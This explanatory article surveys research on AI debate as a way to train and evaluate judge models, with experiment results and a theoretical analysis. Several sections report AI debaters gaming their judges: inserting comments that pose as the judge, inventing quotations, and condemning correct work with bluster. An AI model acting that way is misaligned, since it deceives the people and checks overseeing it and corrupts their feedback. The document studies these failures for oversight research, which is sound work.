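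Proponents of debate hope that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. A judge that can't find the mistake in a long solution may still recognise it once a critic quotes the faulty line. OpenAI's verifier evaluated one prover at a time, whereas a debate judge sees arguments from both sides before it decides.

### Who decides the winner

Part of the inspiration for debate came from programs that mastered Go by playing against themselves. Such a program can include an evaluator that predicts who will win from a given position. The rules of Go determine the winner, regardless of the evaluator's prediction. If the evaluator gave Black a 90% chance of winning and White wins, the label is 0, and the update moves the evaluator's prediction toward 0.

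A debate has no such count, because the judge decides who wins. Suppose a judge reads a debate about the solution with 31 pictures and accepts the solution with a probability of 0.82. If the outcome is then used as the judge's training label, that label is "accept" with the same probability of 0.82. The average update is therefore zero, as it is for any judge trained on samples of its own verdicts. The debaters still learn from the outcome what persuades this judge.

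A less circular way to use the outcome is to make the judge's verdict after the debate the training label for its verdict on the answer alone. The judge knows more after the debate, so this label could correct a mistake that the critic exposed. Whether it would depends on how accurate the later verdicts are, and on whether they stay accurate while the debaters train to win.

### Debates before any training

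Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*When does debate help a weak judge?*, 2026) measured the accuracy of such labels using debaters that had not been trained to win. A strong model answered programming tasks or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged the answers. In one condition, the strong model defended its answer unopposed. In the other, a second copy of that model decided for itself whether to agree with the answer and argued for its view.

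In three of five model pairings, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 14 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and wrong answers equally. It made no clear difference in the other two. The improvement came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers.

One task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program treated a request as impossible only if s was below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

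Debate outcomes work as training labels only if the judge checks what the critic claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, the critic correctly reported that a program failed when n = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0, which the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. Real checking was involved in 82% of that judge's correct verdicts with one-sided advocacy and 31% of its correct verdicts in debates.

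### Training against a debate judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested what happens when the debaters do train to win. They trained one Gemini model to play two roles. As Alice, it solved competition mathematics problems, and as Bob, it criticised Alice's solutions. A smaller, frozen Gemini model read the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

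In a comparison run without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or a critic. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its scores rose while accuracy fell.

With Bob, accuracy took longer to peak but then stayed close to its peak.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
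|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between training on the judge and training on true answers. The gain of two percentage points is modest, but the stability matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

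Debate worked this well only because the researchers capped Bob's criticism at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run, though he could still reason privately at any length. In early runs without a cap, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Even with the cap, Bob used capital letters and bold text and told the judge that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In one version of the setup, he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he received reward only for votes against Alice.

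The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply partly offset the damage.

DeepMind's team doesn't need Bob to be honest, because after training they keep only Alice's first answer from the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Such debates may be reasonable for training Alice, but they would produce poor labels for a judge.

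### Harsh criticism and better answers

A smaller 2026 study from MATS, an AI safety research programme, found a more severe form of the same weakness. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model debated competition mathematics problems before a frozen 8-billion-parameter judge. In the longer version, the critic spoke twice and had the last word.

After about 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate in the longer debates, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not it had found a fault. Often it called the solution correct, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also became less accurate, but more slowly.

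The proposer's solutions nevertheless kept improving. With the weaker judge, the proposer's final accuracy was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on the answer key. The study reports one run of each kind, so the ranking could partly be luck.

The difficulty of the problems may explain why the critic behaved worse here than at DeepMind. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in the MATS study could already solve most of its problems. If most solutions are correct, a critic that reports only real faults will usually lose, so bluffing is the easiest way to increase its reward.

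### Useful rewards, bad labels

A policy can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because the policy's update depends only on how each answer scores relative to the others. In a made-up example, a proposer writes 100 solutions, 60 of them correct, and each accepted solution earns a reward of 1.

| | Mild critic | Harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 54 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
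| Wrong solutions accepted | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Average advantage of a correct solution | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Average advantage of a wrong solution | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Verdicts that match the truth | 74 | 60 |

Under the harsh critic, the judge rejects most correct solutions but an even larger share of wrong ones. Correct solutions still have a positive advantage, so the proposer learns to write more of them. The update is only a quarter weaker than before.

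Neither team updated its judge, so the effects of training on these verdicts are inferred. If a judge trained on them, 36 of the 60 correct solutions would be labeled "wrong". For a judge that sees the whole debate, training on samples of its own verdicts would again change nothing on average, while training on majority votes would entrench its mistakes. The critic could then win more easily by being harsh, and the next batch of labels would be worse.

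A judge that sees only the solution would learn to reject good work. Developers might not notice, because its false positive rate would fall from 50% to 10% in this example. They would also have to track how many correct solutions it rejects.

Labels from DeepMind's word-limited debates would probably be better, since for much of the run the judge stayed about as accurate as it was at the start. A judge updated on them might learn to ignore comments that pose as its own. It would also learn to accept any kind of error that Bob regularly missed or failed to explain in 150 words.

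Kenton and colleagues favour debate over updating the judge during training. They expect debate to hold up better as models improve, because the policy's own abilities help the judge. But the two methods are compatible, since developers can use the judge's verdicts to reward the debaters while training the judge on something else.

### True labels and someone else's debates

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes an early version of this arrangement. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer. The judge trained on the correct answers.

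After 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. Another judge trained on the same answers without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from reading the debates better. However, there was no clear sign that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate.

True labels help less if they go to the critic and the judge stays frozen. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train the critic, Bob, in two ways. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when that was his whole task, but he made slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the frozen judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its feedback was too noisy.

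A judge trained on labelled debates has another problem if the debaters were trained on the same questions, because their arguments may differ from the ones they write about new questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Beyond Risk Cues*, where they trained a judge to recognise scam videos. One debater always argues that the video is a scam, and the other that it isn't. Both were first trained on arguments written by GPT-5.5, which was given the correct label.

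The researchers split their 5,290 training videos into two halves, trained a debater on each, and had each debater write debates about the half it hadn't trained on. The judge then learned from these debates and some written by GPT-5.5, always with labels that people had checked. This method, called cross-fitting, gives the judge practice with the kind of argument it will meet later.

One video is titled "Is Bitconnect a scam?" The defence cited the title as evidence that the video was an investigation. The prosecution cited the description, which invited viewers to join through the creator's link. A program had checked both quotations against the source and found them genuine. The correct label was "scam". Labels like this can teach a judge to assess whether an argument's conclusion follows from its evidence, which checking the quotations can't show.

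The table shows results for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts that the judge abandoned after reading a misleading argument.

| Judge | Accuracy | Harmless look-alikes called scams | Correct verdicts abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.3% | 34.8% | 8.5% |
| Untrained, with a debate | 80.9% | 39.6% | Not reported |
| Trained on labels alone | 92.7% | 7.6% | 12.9% |
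| Trained on labels and debates | 93.4% | 4.4% | 2.2% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the labels. Debate without training made the judge slightly worse. Training on labelled debates mainly made the judge harder to mislead, whereas training on labels alone made it easier to mislead. Debates had the same benefit for a second base model, where the share of abandoned verdicts fell from 12.2% to 4.4%.

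GPT-5.5 also wrote the misleading arguments for the test, so the judge had already trained on arguments in a similar style. The main comparisons don't isolate the effect of cross-fitting, since they vary whether the judge trains on debates but not who wrote them. These debaters also only imitated GPT-5.5's arguments and never trained to beat this judge. If they did, their arguments would keep changing, and the developers would have to repeatedly produce new debates and train the judge on them.

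### Human verdicts

Where nobody has true labels, people can judge the debates. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a version of GPT-4 on human verdicts from two earlier studies. As in Radhakrishnan's experiment, the debaters could read a story, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. They used 851 debates and 760 transcripts in which a single "consultant" argued for one answer. Each label recorded the person's choice and their confidence in it.

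About 10% of those choices, or some 160 labels, may have been wrong. The judge would learn to be fooled by the same arguments that had fooled people. Even so, the labels corrected one serious fault. Before this training, the judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

Arnesen and colleagues then froze the judge and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to win debates in front of it. This training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without opposition produced no such improvement. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. They also tended to win in front of a different, untrained judge, so they probably hadn't just exploited the first judge's quirks.

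In this experiment, the judge seems to have benefited mostly from seeing evidence for both sides, and having the debaters oppose each other may have helped less than it seems. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading arguments for both answers from consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Debates with one turn each, which left no room for a reply, worked as well as debates with two.

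The judge never trained on the new debaters' arguments, so the human labels couldn't correct any mistakes that those arguments caused. Developers could collect new verdicts in each round, as Anthropic did for ordinary answers.

For part of the consultant data, the judge saw only the opening speeches, but the label was the verdict after the third speeches. Arnesen and colleagues argue that later verdicts are more accurate. Training on these labels teaches the judge to predict what it would conclude after seeing more speeches.

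### Predicting a later verdict

Evan Hubinger proposed a training method based on this idea in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model predicts what a person will believe after hearing the relevant arguments, and a second model, the adversary, tries to change that prediction. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows.

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the person will end up answering yes.
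2. The adversary writes the argument that should change this estimate the most, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new estimate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the estimate settles.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. This is the label for every estimate along the way.

Developers then keep the predictor and discard the adversary. Hubinger compares the estimate to a price in a prediction market. Suppose a share that pays one dollar if the answer is yes costs 40 cents. A trader with an argument that will raise the probability to 80% can buy shares, publish the argument and expect to double their money. If the price is stable, traders presumably have no such arguments left.

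The same method could train a judge model on its own later verdicts. In the earlier example, the judge first accepts the solution with 31 pictures with a probability of 0.82. Suppose the adversary writes that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, the judge's probability drops to 0.05, and no further argument changes it. The label for the first verdict is 0.05, so the update lowers the judge's score. Unlike a label drawn from the first verdict, this one reflects the error the judge had missed, and training on it could teach the judge to check the addition without help.

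But the estimate settles when no available argument changes the judge's mind, which can happen even when the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge scores a correct solution 0.90, harsh criticism with no substance lowers the score to 0.20, and no defence raises it again. The label is now 0.20, and the update trains the judge to reject a correct solution. The judge in the MATS study could easily have produced labels like this.

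Hubinger acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. As a partial remedy, he suggests letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings to expose their lies. This requires tools that can detect a lie inside a model and a judge that accepts the evidence.

Some questions may need more argument than anyone has time for. In a discussion of the proposal, one reader asked how the method would handle a person in 1690 who wanted to know whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries since, and that person's opinion might have settled long before anyone thought of the most important arguments.

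The adversary must also maximise only the reward for its next argument. If it maximised its total reward instead, it could present half the evidence to move the estimate from 50% to 90%, then the other half to move it back to 50%. It would be rewarded for 80 points of movement even though the evidence as a whole left the estimate unchanged.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested, without training any model, whether later verdicts are better. Two copies of the same model played the predictor and the adversary for up to ten estimates. The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and last estimates, using 16 models and five sets of factual, commonsense and ethical questions.

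The last verdict was usually more accurate. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 11 to 18 percentage points on every question set. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model lost accuracy on four of the five sets. Part of the gain may come from having another chance to think, because the comparison doesn't include a model that reconsidered without an adversary. The stopping rule was also loose, since it counted an estimate as settled if the last three values were within 0.2 of each other. An estimate could move from 0.41 to 0.59, reversing the verdict, and still count as settled.

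### When the judge is occasionally wrong

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematically how much harm a few wrong verdicts can do. In its model, two debaters receive a series of yes-or-no questions. For each one, they propose an answer, exchange arguments and see the judge's verdict, but never see the true answer.

The judge follows a fixed rule, but the debaters know only that it belongs to a known set of possible rules. Under each rule in the set, a debater who argues well enough for one particular answer can guarantee a verdict for it, whatever the opponent replies. Under the judge's actual rule, that answer is the true one. A mistake is a proposed answer that is false.

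Debate outcomes can hide mistakes even when the judge always follows its rule. In one example, the same question comes up every time, and only one of two arguments is decisive. If the proposer uses the other argument, the verdict depends on the opponent's reply. There is a 1/4 chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the opponent always concedes, the judge then accepts the wrong answer every time, and the proposer never has a reason to change it. On average, at least a quarter of answers are wrong, yet the proposer loses at most 1.5 debates in total. If the opponent contests every answer instead, the average number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

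Wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction. Let d be the largest number of mistakes that the best debaters can be forced to make when every verdict follows the rule, and let k be the number of verdicts that don't. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels lead to roughly k mistakes plus smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some debate problems, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. They also describe a strategy that makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average in any problem where d is finite.

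Suppose there are 10,000 questions, 1% of the verdicts are wrong, and d is 10. With k = 100, ordinary learning would lead to somewhat more than 100 mistakes, while a bad case for debate could lead to on the order of 1,000.

One of their examples shows why. The true answer is the same for every question, either always yes or always no, and there are four possible pairs of arguments about each question. Three of the pairs lead to the right verdict and one leads to the wrong verdict, but the debaters don't know which. If the judge follows its rule, right verdicts outnumber wrong ones, and the debaters can find the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average. Now suppose the judge breaks its rule on a third of the questions and always gives the wrong verdict on those. The chance of a right verdict is

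2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2

The verdicts are now no more informative than coin flips. The judge misjudges about k of 3k questions. The debaters can only guess on all 3k, and they get about 1.5k wrong.

The result describes the worst case, where problems are constructed to be difficult and misjudged questions are placed where they do the most damage. It also assumes that the two debaters cooperate to find the true answer instead of each trying to win. Competition can be worse even when the judge makes no errors. In one such example, competing debaters can be wrong on half of all questions, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

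Finally, the theory concerns debaters that learn from a judge whose rule never changes. Training a judge on its own verdicts would change its rule with every update, so a wrong verdict could affect how it decides later debates. The theorems don't establish how many mistakes would result.
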